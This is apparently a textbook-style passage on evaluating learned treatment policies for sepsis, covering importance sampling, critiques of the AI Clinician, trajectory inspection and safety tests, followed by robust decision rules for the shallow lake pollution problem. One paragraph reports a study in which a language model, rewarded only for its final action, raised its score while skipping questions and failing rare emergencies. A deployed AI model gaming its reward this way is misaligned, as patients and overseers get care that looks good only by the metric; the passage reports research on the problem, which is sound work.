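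$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

Suppose the new policy always gives one particular dose in each state. Doctors gave this dose to half of the patients in the first state, a quarter in the second and 80% in the third. The ratios are 1/0.5, 1/0.25 and 1/0.8, and their product is 10. A patient who received the recommended dose all three times therefore counts as ten patients, because doctors treat only about one such patient in ten this way. If the doctor chose a different dose even once, the new policy's probability at that step is zero, so the patient's weight is zero whatever the outcome.

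With $G_i$ for the return of patient $i$, the ordinary and the weighted estimate are

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

*Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) explains the choice between the ordinary and weighted estimates. Under suitable assumptions, the ordinary estimate is correct on average, but it can vary enormously from sample to sample. The weighted estimate has some bias but often varies less. Komorowski and colleagues used the weighted estimate.

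Both estimates need overlap, meaning that doctors must sometimes have taken each action the new policy would take. They also require the recorded state to include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. Nobody can test this second condition from the records alone.

Even with perfect records, few patients count. If a fixed policy matches the doctors half the time, independently at each step, the share of 15-step trajectories that match throughout is

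$$0.5^{15} = \frac{1}{32{,}768} \approx 0.00003,$$

or about 3 in 100,000. Among the 79,073 admissions in the second database, one would expect two or three such patients, each with a weight of 32,768. If only one patient matches, the weighted estimate is simply that patient's outcome. Fifteen steps is a realistic length, since the average in the Boston data was 14.4.

Komorowski and colleagues avoided weights of exactly zero by having the policy take its recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. The softened policy follows its recommendations at all 15 steps with probability $0.99^{15}$, or 86%. In a very large sample with full overlap, the trajectories that match the recommendations at every step would therefore carry 86% of the weight, although they make up only 3 in 100,000 trajectories.

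Analysts can check for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If one patient in a sample of 100 has a weight of 99 and the other 99 patients have a weight of 1 each, the sample is equivalent to about four equally weighted patients.

The published values are another reason for caution. Komorowski and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a patient who survives a 15-step trajectory contributes about 87 rather than 100. An average of 84.5 would then mean that almost all the heavily weighted patients survived, unless their trajectories were much shorter. In the whole database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital.

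### How a policy of giving no drugs can score well

Komorowski and colleagues also estimated the value of a policy that never gives fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They took this as a sign that something was wrong with the model or the evaluation. Matsson and Johansson later found the same pattern in their replication, using several methods of estimating the doctors' probabilities.

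An example with 1,000 patients and a single decision shows how this can happen:

| | Patients | Doctors treat | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 800 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Severe cases | 200 | 100% | 60% | 20% |

The doctors save 760 mild cases and 120 severe ones, a survival rate of 88%. If nobody received treatment, 760 mild cases and 40 severe ones would survive, a rate of 80%. But the only untreated patients in the records are 400 mild cases, of whom 95% survived. If the recorded state doesn't distinguish mild from severe cases, importance sampling gives each untreated patient a weight of 2.5, and the estimated survival rate without treatment is 95%.

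Recording severity doesn't fix the weighted estimate, which still uses only untreated patients, all of them mild, and still comes to 95%. The gap in the data is now visible, since there are no untreated severe cases, but an analyst who looks only at the final number won't notice it.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) give much the same explanation in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The estimate for the no-drug policy discards everyone who received a drug, so it covers only the healthiest patients and can't fairly be compared with estimates for other policies. They deny that the AI Clinician benefits from the same bias, arguing that a policy that had learned from it would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas theirs would give vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors.

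The reply explains the no-drug result well, but it is less convincing about the AI Clinician. The policy's recommending plenty of drugs is little evidence about which patients determine its estimated value. Jeter and colleagues worry about very sick patients who die despite good care. These deaths lower the doctors' score but barely affect the AI Clinician's score if it recommended a different treatment. Komorowski and colleagues answer that a case drops out of the estimate whenever the policy and the doctors disagree, regardless of who was right, and that they see no sign of a preference for the least sick patients. That describes the formula correctly, but it doesn't make the remaining patients representative.

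They also showed that their transition probabilities reproduce the data well. In 2.5 million trajectories simulated under the doctors' policy, mortality was 22.47%, compared with an actual mortality of 22.5%. However, this tests the model only on treatments doctors already chose, so the model could still be wrong about what would happen under a different policy.

As further evidence, the original paper reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Vasopressor doses were close 58% of the time. But patients received a vasopressor only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points come from periods when doctors gave none. Patients who don't need a vasopressor, and for whom the AI Clinician recommends little or none, tend to survive. Patients whose doses matched could therefore have low mortality even if the recommendations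 brought no benefit.

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician and presented a patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the program recommended no treatment. This example is weaker evidence than their argument about the estimates, because their version used one-hour steps and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The reply adds that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours, which suggests unusual circumstances.

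### Survival or blood pressure

In the same exchange, Jeter and colleagues object that scoring a trajectory by survival alone leaves out short-term aims such as adequate blood pressure, so the program may never learn what the drugs are for. The four-hour steps make this harder because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one step, and the average for that step may be normal. From such records, a program could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

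Komorowski and colleagues concede that four-hour time steps are coarse but defend the reward. Patients care about survival, and trials have found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets. Treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels have sometimes made long-term survival worse. Rewarding good readings at every step could therefore produce a policy that improves those readings but increases deaths.

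They are right that survival should decide which policy is better. But a reward that comes only at the end makes it hard for a program to learn which earlier decisions helped. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studied this in simulated tasks outside sepsis, where a language model asks for medical findings and then chooses an action. When only the final action earned a reward, training often raised the average score even though the model stopped asking after one question or failed on rare emergencies. Extra reward for informative questions helped in the diagnostic task, although its test set contained only two high-risk cases. In the dosing task, too much of this reward made the model ask too many questions.

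### Reading simulated courses beside real ones

Importance sampling gives a single number, which doesn't show what the policy would do to a patient. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code with 20,090 admissions. To examine its policy more directly, they simulated how selected patients would fare under its recommendations and had the simulated courses read alongside the patients' medical records.

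Reading thousands of trajectories is impractical, so the researchers looked for suspicious ones. They searched for states where the policy recommends aggressive treatment that doctors almost never give, and for patients who did much worse in reality than in the simulation. Either could be a real discovery, but a flaw in the model is more likely.

One patient was recovering well in intensive care after heart surgery and moved to an ordinary ward the next day. Her state appears 632 times in the training data. The doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was 30 millilitres of fluid, barely enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial dose of vasopressor, a combination that doctors had chosen only six times. She already had signs of fluid in her lungs, so this would probably have increased the danger.

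The simulated courses were odd in other ways too. In two of the five, the patient left intensive care within four hours of receiving a vasopressor, whereas doctors would first reduce the drug and monitor her. Her simulated blood pressure hardly changed after the dose, although vasopressors normally act within half an hour.

Another patient died, but all five simulated courses that began in the same state ended in survival. According to the medical record, a scan during the stay revealed a large lung tumour, and the patient died of respiratory failure. The doctors had not yet found the tumour when the simulated courses began, and the program could hardly have detected it from the vital signs and laboratory values at that point.

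Across the whole dataset, Ji and colleagues found that the model was biased towards discharge, partly because of how the data was prepared. The recording window is a plausible cause. It covers at most 80 hours, and the last step leads straight to 90-day survival or death, even if the patient is still in intensive care. A quarter of the patients in the Boston data stayed for a week or longer. In the model, a patient who is still on a vasopressor when the window closes and later survives looks like one who recovered immediately after the dose.

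They also linked the high vasopressor doses to small samples. A program that picks the action with the highest estimated value will often pick one whose estimate is high only by chance. Suppose ten rarely used treatments each succeed 80% of the time, and the records contain six patients for each. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeded in all six patients is about 95%. The program would then choose that treatment over a common one that succeeds 85% of the time. The requirement of at least five observations does little to prevent this.

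Ji and colleagues want researchers to repeat the process, correcting the design after each round. Their findings suggest some fairly clear corrections. The model needs a separate state for patients who are still in intensive care when the window closes, and shorter time steps to show how blood pressure responds to a vasopressor. Recommendations should also be based on far more than five or six past cases.

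The method can reveal faults in a policy but can't show that the policy is sound, because it examines only a few extreme cases. Doctors may also misjudge a good policy, since they are likely to be suspicious of any departure from normal practice. For example, a recommendation to give vasopressors earlier might look wrong to them and still save lives. But they would be right to reject a prediction that patients will leave intensive care while still on a vasopressor.

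### The rule, its consequences and trust

Interpretability here covers understanding a rule, understanding its likely effects, and trusting it, which don't always go together. The rule "never give drugs" is very easy to understand, but the estimates of its consequences were badly misleading, and no doctor would trust it. A doctor may also trust a recommendation without understanding the rule or its likely effects.

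The AI Clinician's rule is a table that anyone can print out, but each row stands for a cluster defined by 48 variables, which doctors can't recognise at the bedside. Komorowski and colleagues called the recommendations clinically interpretable because the variables that best predicted them were mostly sensible ones. Jeter and colleagues object that a ranking of variables doesn't explain any individual dose. They imagine a policy that copies the doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. The reply accepts the limit for individual patients but argues that the ranking would expose this policy, because other illnesses would appear near the top. That would be a useful warning, but a ranking of importance doesn't show whether those patients receive more treatment or less.

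Matsson and Johansson explain the estimate of a policy's consequences instead. Their program selects a small number of real patients as prototypes, ten in the main experiment. It predicts what doctors would do for a new patient from the two prototypes she most resembles. One prototype received low doses of fluid and vasopressor throughout, while another received much more aggressive treatment. The value of a policy then divides into contributions from patients who resemble each prototype,

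$$V(\pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{10} P(J_t = j)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R \mid J_t = j\right],$$

where $J_t$ is the prototype assigned to a patient at time $t$ and $R$ is the final reward. In the example with 1,000 patients, such a breakdown would show that the 95% for giving no drugs rests entirely on people who resemble the mild cases. A doctor could see at once that the estimate covers no one who was seriously ill. The prototype models gave estimates similar to those of most of the less transparent methods, including the high score for giving no drugs. The method therefore helps a reader notice a bad estimate, but it doesn't correct it.

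A related approach picks out the moments at which a policy's choices matter most. Osika, Zatarain-Salazar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Trade-offs*, measure the importance of a state by the difference in value between its best and worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a q^\pi(s,a).$$

They describe each policy by its five most important states. They then group policies that are similar in both behaviour and average results, because policies with similar averages can carry very different risks.

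For sepsis, this measure would mostly select very sick patients, for whom the estimates are least reliable. In the system from *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), the values of different actions are similar for stable patients, because a mistake can be corrected an hour later. As a patient deteriorates, the values differ more and the system's own measure of uncertainty rises. The system chooses every hour from only nine actions, so that each has more precedents. For each action, it presents the range of possible outcomes rather than a single value.

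The sickest cases are also hard to interpret. Shortly before patients died, the system almost always recommended vasopressors, while doctors gave them about 40% of the time, and less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues don't conclude that the doctors were wrong. Some families had decided with the doctors to stop intensive treatment, and the training data did not include those decisions.

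Whether doctors follow recommendations is a separate question. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, gave 24 intensive-care clinicians real patient cases and advice from the AI Clinician, and asked them to think aloud. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the advice and in their own decisions, but apparently did not make them follow the advice more often. Some clinicians ignored the advice, some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and some relied on at least part of the advice in every decision. Others negotiated, following parts of a recommendation and adjusting, rejecting or postponing the rest.

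The published value of the AI Clinician's policy assumes that doctors follow it almost all the time, so it doesn't apply when they negotiate. If a doctor accepts the recommended vasopressor but postpones the fluid, the patient's trajectory follows neither the policy nor the doctor's usual practice. More trust in the advice isn't necessarily better. Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed advice regardless of its quality and novices relied too much on bad advice.

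### Safety tests and later policies

Some dangers are clear enough to test for directly. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so an abrupt dose change quickly affects the patient. A tester can count such changes in a policy's recommendations without knowing who would have survived. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor and colleagues (2022) defined four hazardous situations in sepsis treatment and checked how often the AI Clinician and the doctors made an unsafe choice. The AI Clinician made unsafe choices less often than the doctors in three situations, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. Retraining the program with penalties for unsafe choices added to the reward made it safer without reducing its estimated performance. Like the safety measures for driving, these tests detect only the hazards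 that someone has defined.

Hospital records may not even contain enough information to find a better policy. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, trained models on more than two million hourly records from 33,779 patients to predict changes in the severity of illness over the next 6 to 18 hours. The predictions were almost equally good with and without information about treatment, and replacing the real doses with those of other patients made little difference. The doses did vary, but the differences were barely detectable in the severity scores.

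The treatments may still have an effect. Doctors may stay within a range where moderately different doses work about equally well, or the models may have failed to use the information. In either case, a program's own estimate isn't enough evidence that it has found much better doses in similar records.

One response is to ask a narrower question. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou et al., JAMA, 2025) studied when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. Doctors had started it in 31% of patients. The learned rule would start it in 87%, usually at a lower dose of norepinephrine than the doctors did. When the doctors' decisions agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were about 19% lower. A yes-or-no decision about one drug leaves fewer ways to depart from the policy than a choice among 25 combinations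 of doses, so overlap is less of a problem. But the evidence is still retrospective, and the patients whose treatment agreed with the rule may have differed from the others in ways that the adjustment did not capture.

Other work changes what counts as a good result, because a reward based only on survival gives the same score to a patient who goes home healthy and one who needs dialysis for life. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read discharge summaries and rate each patient's course from 1, death after a rapid decline, to 5, survival with a good recovery. A second program learned to reward each step so that trajectories with higher ratings had higher total rewards. In retrospective tests, policies trained on this reward were associated with more days without organ support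 and faster recovery from shock than policies trained on outcomes alone, and with similar mortality, the most important criterion. This comparison assumes that the retrospective estimates are right.

The ratings contain a value judgement. The training method requires the same minimum difference in reward between a 2 (death after a long illness) and a 3 (survival with severe complications) as between a 4 (partial recovery) and a 5 (good recovery). Many patients would consider the step from death to survival far larger. Tan and colleagues also report mortality, organ support and shock separately, which at least lets readers apply their own weights.

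Only a prospective trial, in which doctors treat new patients with the help of the policy, can show whether any of these recommendations saves lives. Komorowski and colleagues said in 2018 that the AI Clinician needed one, and in 2023 Sivaraman and colleagues noted that none had taken place. A randomised trial wouldn't depend on finding matching old trajectories, and patients would be assigned to policies at random, so severity of illness could not distort the comparison. But each group would need about 4,100 patients to detect a fall in mortality from 40% to 37% at the usual 5% significance and 80% power.

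## Robust rules for a lake with a pollution threshold

A town deciding how much to pollute its only lake can't run a trial, because too much pollution may do permanent damage and there is no second lake for comparison. The shallow lake problem, a standard test case for such decisions, is based on a model that the ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues published in 1999. A hypothetical town profits from farming and industry that release phosphorus into the lake. The water stays clear until the phosphorus level passes a threshold, then turns murky, and it may stay murky even if the town stops all releases.

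### How the lake tips

Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, write the model as

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t.$$

$X_t$ is the phosphorus level in year $t$, in arbitrary units. The town chooses its release $a_t$, while the natural inflow $Y_t$ varies at random. The fraction is phosphorus that returns to the water from the sediment. It is tiny in a clean lake, rises steeply as phosphorus builds up, and levels off near 1. A larger $q$ makes the rise steeper. The last term is the share $b$ of its phosphorus that the lake loses each year, for example through its outflow.

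Without any inflow, the level stays constant when the return from the sediment equals the loss. For $q = 2$ and $X > 0$, this means

$$\frac{X^2}{1+X^2} = bX \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; bX^2 - X + b = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; X = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4b^2}}{2b}.$$

With $b = 0.42$ the solutions are 0.54 and 1.84. Below 0.54, the lake loses more phosphorus than the sediment returns, so it clears. Between 0.54 and 1.84 the reverse is true, and the level climbs to 1.84 even if the town adds no phosphorus. If $b$ were above 0.5, the equation would have no solution, and the lake would always recover once the inflows stopped.

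However, a natural inflow of 0.02 every year lowers the point of no return. A lake above about 0.45 cannot recover even if the town releases nothing more. The lake can absorb a steady total of at most 0.046 a year, so the town can release about 0.026.

Suppose the level is 0.40 and each unit of release earns the town 0.4. A release of 0.10 then earns 0.04 this year, ten times as much as a release of 0.01. Afterwards the town releases nothing, and the natural inflow stays at 0.02:

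| Release in the first year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | **0.55** | 0.67 | 1.52 |

The larger release makes lasting harm to the lake inevitable from the first year, but the level doesn't pass the threshold of 0.54 until the sixth. A score that penalised each year above the threshold would apply no penalty for the first five years. The same release into a clean lake would have produced the same benefit of 0.04 without lasting harm, because the level would have peaked at 0.12.

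### Four criteria for the town

Quinn, Reed and Keller (2017), in *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management of deeply uncertain socio-ecological tipping points*, studied a version of the problem with conflicting objectives and release rules that respond to the lake. Bartholomew and Kwakkel build on that version and score a policy on four criteria, using many simulated runs with different random inflows:

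- benefit, the average over runs of $\sum_t \alpha\, a_t\, \delta^t$, where $\alpha$ is the gain per unit released and $\delta$ is a discount factor;
- phosphorus, the highest yearly level after averaging each year over all runs;
- reliability, the share of all simulated years in which the level is below the threshold;
- inertia, the share of years in which the release changes by less than 0.01.

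Inertia is a measure of feasibility, since farms and factories can't easily change their emissions from one year to the next.

The benefit formula does not subtract damage to the lake, so only the other criteria can count in favour of a town that protects it. Over 100 years, with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.98$, a town that releases 0.10 every year earns 1.73 and destroys the lake. If natural inflow stays at 0.02, a town that keeps the level below 0.54 can earn at most about 0.55.

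The phosphorus measure averages over runs first, as utility of the average (SER) does. If one run in ten loses the lake and reaches 1.9 while the others stay at 0.2, the average is 0.37, which looks safe. Reliability counts years in each run separately, so the losses lower it. But a reliability of 80% can mean that every run loses the lake after 80 years, or that a fifth of the runs lose it almost immediately.

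Inertia is easy to calculate incorrectly. In *lake_models.py*, part of the EMA Workbench software library for this kind of analysis, the cut-off for a large change is 0.02. The function for fixed schedules counts the years with large changes, although more inertia is supposed to be better. The function for feedback rules counts every year without a large increase, so it counts a sudden cut of any size as steady.

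### Searching for a rule

Reservoir engineers face similar problems and often use stochastic dynamic programming, which relies on the Bellman recursion. Giuliani, Castelletti and colleagues (2015), in *Curses, Tradeoffs, and Scalable Management*, name three "curses" that limit this method in practice: dimensionality, modelling and multiple objectives. The lake adds another difficulty, because the highest pollution level over a century is not a sum of yearly rewards.

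Direct policy search avoids the recursion. The analyst chooses a formula for the policy with a few adjustable parameters, simulates complete trajectories for each setting, and scores the results on every criterion. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random settings, discards the worse ones, and combines and alters the better ones to create new candidates. After many rounds, the remaining policies approximate the Pareto front. The analyst can use any criterion that can be calculated from simulated trajectories, including a maximum or a count of sudden changes.

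The EMA Workbench rule for the lake has five parameters, $c_1$, $c_2$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and $w$:

$$a(X) = w\left|\frac{X-c_1}{r_1}\right|^3 + (1-w)\left|\frac{X-c_2}{r_2}\right|^3,$$

with a minimum release of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.10. If both $c$'s are 0.5 and both $r$'s are 1, the formula reduces to $|X-0.5|^3$. The town then releases 0.10 into a clean lake, 0.064 at a level of 0.1, 0.027 at 0.2 and only 0.01 from about 0.3 upwards. Above 0.72 the release rises again, but by then the lake is lost anyway.

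A fixed schedule sets every release in advance. This table compares the rule with a schedule of 0.025 every year, starting from a clean lake:

| | Schedule | Feedback rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural inflow 0.02 | settles at 0.19 | settles at 0.20 |
| Benefit over 100 years | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Natural inflow 0.03 | **passes 0.54 in year 31** | settles at 0.25 |

With the higher inflow, the rule lowers the release to about 0.016 a year because the phosphorus level is higher. The town does not need to know that the inflow has changed. The town also earns more under the rule in the first case, because the rule uses the clean lake's spare capacity early. However, this requires cutting the release by more than 0.01 twice in the first few years, so the rule's inertia is at most 98%, compared with 100% for the schedule.

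### Rules against schedules

Quinn and colleagues found that feedback rules improved the quality and robustness of the trade-offs and greatly reduced the computation needed. A schedule that sets a separate release for each year of a century has 100 numbers to optimise, while the rule has five. Bartholomew and Kwakkel used 500,000 evaluations per search for schedules and 100,000 for rules.

To measure robustness, they also took the policies found for one reference future and tested them in 10,000 others. For each criterion, they recorded the share of futures in which a policy met a minimum standard. They summarised each set of policies by its hypervolume, which is how much of the space of possible scores the set matches or exceeds. If hypervolume is measured from the lowest possible scores, a policy that met every standard in every future would give a value of 1. The feedback rules reached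 0.153 and the schedules 0.044. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2018), in *Comparing many-objective robust decision making and multi-objective robust optimization for the lake problem*, had already reported that feedback rules found for a single reference future stayed fairly robust, but schedules did poorly.

More feedback doesn't always help, though. Bartholomew and Kwakkel also tried a rule that sets releases from a reading of the lake taken only every ten years, since real towns need time to adjust. When they searched in the reference future alone, this rule's hypervolume was 0.010, lower than that of the schedules. A reading can be badly out of date after nine years of releases based on it. The result doesn't fit their conclusion that policies become more robust as they become more adaptive.

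Interpretability is less of a problem for the lake than for larger systems. A mayor could not interpret the five parameters, but the finished rule is one curve, which a short table can replace. Quinn and Reed (2015), in *Improving Multi-Objective Management of Water Quality Tipping Points*, describe such rules as a way to formalise triggers for pollution control. A rule for several connected reservoirs, however, depends on many inputs at once. Ritter, Corzo and colleagues (2020), in *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems*, say that operators generally avoid black-box functions for real-time control. The researchers therefore searched over 12 parameters of ordinary operating rules for five reservoirs in Colombia, such as the target level in a dam. They acknowledge that these rules may perform worse than more flexible functions.

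A rule can also use forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning of Multi Timescale Forecast Information for Designing Operating Policies* (2025) extends direct policy search to learn simultaneously how to process forecasts and how to act on them. The usual procedure selects and processes the forecasts first, then optimises the policy. The test case is Lake Como in Italy, where operators have to manage both floods and droughts, and the forecasts range from the next few days to the coming season.

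### When nobody knows the probabilities

The random inflows in these simulations come from a known distribution. Deep uncertainty is more severe. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* (Eker and Kwakkel, 2018) uses the term for situations in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, how to describe the system, which probabilities to assign, or how to value the outcomes. They can list possible futures but can't say how likely each one is.

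For the lake, Bartholomew and Kwakkel treat five quantities as deeply uncertain:

| | Reference future | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rate $b$ | 0.42 | 0.1 to 0.45 |
| Recycling exponent $q$ | 2.0 | 2.0 to 4.5 |
| Average natural inflow | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of inflow | 0.0017 | 0.001 to 0.005 |
| Discount factor $\delta$ | 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

The reference future is optimistic about $b$, the lake's capacity to clean itself. In some of the other futures, no policy can keep the lake below its pollution threshold. Suppose $b$ is 0.1, $q$ is 2 and natural inflow is 0.01, the lowest value in its range. The threshold is then only 0.10. Even if the town releases nothing, the level rises by at least 0.0075 every year until it passes the threshold, which takes at most 14 years.

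Unlike the rest of this list, the discount factor expresses a value judgement about how much the town cares about later residents, which no measurement of the lake could settle. It also has a large effect on the results. If $\alpha$ is 0.4 and releases are capped at 0.10 a year, releasing the maximum every year with $\delta = 0.93$ earns a benefit of only 0.57, below the minimum standard of 0.75. Under the same conditions, no policy can meet the standard with a discount factor below about 0.947, which covers more than a quarter of the range.

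### Two measures of robustness

One way to measure robustness is to count the futures in which a policy meets every minimum standard. For $K$ futures, the share is

$$\text{share}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{k : \pi \text{ meets every standard in future } k\}.$$

Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) use this joint version in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem with a deeply uncertain threshold response*. Bartholomew and Kwakkel calculate a separate share for each criterion, which shows trade-offs more clearly but can make a policy look safer than it is. A policy that meets the phosphorus standard in 60% of futures and the benefit standard in 60% may meet both in only 20%. In their reference future, the two standards are nearly incompatible, because keeping the lake below the threshold limits the benefit to about 0.55.

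Regret compares a policy with the best choice for each future:

$$\text{regret}_k(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} f_k(\pi') - f_k(\pi),$$

where $f_k(\pi)$ is the performance of policy $\pi$ in future $k$. A policy is robust in this sense if its average regret, or its largest regret, is small. ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a course exercise based on an earlier study of a threshold problem, has students calculate both kinds of robustness for the same strategies. They can lead to different choices, as the following invented scores for overall results show. A score of 5 or more is acceptable.

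| Policy | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 | Future 5 | Share acceptable | Largest regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **100%** | 5 | 3.6 |
| Moderate | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 80% | **2** | **1.4** |
| Bold | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 7 | 2.2 |

The cautious policy ranks first by share of acceptable futures, and the moderate policy ranks first by both versions of regret. The policy that ranks last depends on the version of regret, since the bold policy has the largest single regret and the cautious policy has the largest average regret.

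The share depends heavily on the standard. If the town required a score of 6, the cautious policy would drop from 100% to zero. The share also doesn't measure how badly a policy fails, so a 4 in the fifth future counts the same as a 1. Regret reflects that difference, but it depends on which other policies are on the list. In a future where every policy loses the lake, all regrets may be close to zero even though the outcome is terrible. The share is therefore more useful for an irreversible loss, if the standard marks a real boundary such as the survival of the lake. Regret is more useful when outcomes vary gradually and any standard would be arbitrary.

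Eker and Kwakkel divide the average result over all futures by the standard deviation of the results, to reward good results with little variation, and use this ratio alongside the largest regret. Kwakkel (2017), in *robust_optimization_lake_model_dps.py*, applies the same ratio to reliability. The ratio needs care because it can favor a policy that is much worse in every future. A policy with reliabilities of 50%, 50% and 51% in three futures would score about 107, while one with 90%, 100% and 100% would score only about 21 because its results vary more.

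### Many-objective robust decision making

Singh and colleagues demonstrate many-objective robust decision making, a kind of analysis since used in official planning on the Colorado River. Analysts first ask the people affected what they want, what they can do and what they are unsure about. An evolutionary search then finds policies with different trade-offs under baseline assumptions. The participants set their minimum standards only after seeing these policies, and the analysts then test whether the policies meet those standards in many possible futures. If no policy performs acceptably, the participants revise their standards or redefine the problem.

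In the example, policies were fixed schedules that set a new release level every five years. The criteria were total utility, the utility of present and of future residents, average phosphorus and reliability. Unlike the benefit formula above, utility here also accounts for damage from phosphorus. Only natural inflow was uncertain. Singh and colleagues drew 10,000 series of inflows from each of nine distributions, which had averages of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03, with three variances for each average.

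A schedule that maximised utility while ignoring random inflow had 11% reliability when inflow varied. A schedule that maximised expected utility under the baseline distribution reached 98%, just below the required 99%. From the 399 schedules found using all five criteria, Singh and colleagues studied three more closely: one with high utility, one with low phosphorus, and a compromise whose worst score on any criterion was as high as possible.

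The policies performed very differently in the test under deep uncertainty. Both utility-based schedules pushed the lake past its pollution threshold within 20 years in all 30,000 futures with the highest average inflow. The compromise did so in 2 of 90,000 futures. The low-phosphorus schedule kept the lake clean but failed the economic standard. Robustness was hard to predict from a policy's other scores, because some of the compromise's neighbours on the front were much less robust.

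Singh and colleagues conclude that approaches based on utility alone fail here, but their evidence supports a narrower conclusion because their utility maximiser used only the baseline distribution, with an average inflow of 0.02. A town that assigned probabilities to all nine distributions could maximise expected utility over the whole set, which would give it a strong reason to release less. One objection is that people can't agree on those probabilities under deep uncertainty, and Singh and colleagues cite experiments in which people prefer known risks to unknown ones. But counting all futures equally treats them much as if they were equally likely. The utility-based schedules failed in a third of the futures because a third had an average inflow of 0.03. A different selection of distributions would have changed that fraction, so it is not a probability of losing a lake.

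Setting the standards also involves discretion. Every schedule in the multi-criteria set met the original phosphorus standard under baseline conditions, so Singh and colleagues tightened it before testing the schedules under deep uncertainty. Revising standards is a legitimate part of the procedure, but a town council could also revise them to rescue a policy it already favours. Singh and colleagues add that they know of no formal study of how people decide when shown trade-offs in this way.

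### Testing for robustness or searching for it

A search in a single reference future can discard a policy that is slightly worse there but much better elsewhere, before its robustness is tested. Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three procedures. The original procedure searches in the reference future and tests robustness afterwards. The multi-scenario version repeats the search in four more futures in which the first set of policies did badly. Robust optimisation evaluates every candidate in 50 futures during the search and tries to maximise robustness directly.

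All the resulting policies were then tested in the same 10,000 futures. The table gives hypervolumes (larger is better) and the number of model evaluations for one search. Hypervolumes for the reference future can be compared only within a column.

| Search | Robustness, schedules | Robustness, rules | Reference future, schedules | Reference future, rules | Evaluations, schedules | Evaluations, rules |
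|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One future | 0.044 | 0.153 | **0.283** | **0.361** | 0.5 million | 0.1 million |
| Five futures, one at a time | **0.064** | **0.216** | 0.268 | 0.325 | 2.5 million | 0.5 million |
| Robustness over 50 futures | 0.058 | 0.190 | 0.053 | 0.237 | 15 million | 5 million |

Building robustness into the search reduced the hypervolume in the reference future by 81% for schedules and 34% for feedback rules. The search in five futures reduced it by only 5% and 10%, respectively. Bartholomew and Kwakkel call this loss the "price of robustness" and find that the type of policy has no clear influence on it. Schedules lost much more than rules in the reference future, but the results in the four other futures were mixed.

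Part of the loss may come from the number of policies. Robust optimisation produced only 7 schedules and 22 rules, compared with 90 and 110 from the single-future search, and a larger set tends to cover more of the space. The same effect makes the five-future search look more robust than it is. When Bartholomew and Kwakkel pooled the policies from all three searches and compared their robustness scores, every policy from robust optimisation stayed on the Pareto front, but only 6 of the 110 rules from the single-future search did.

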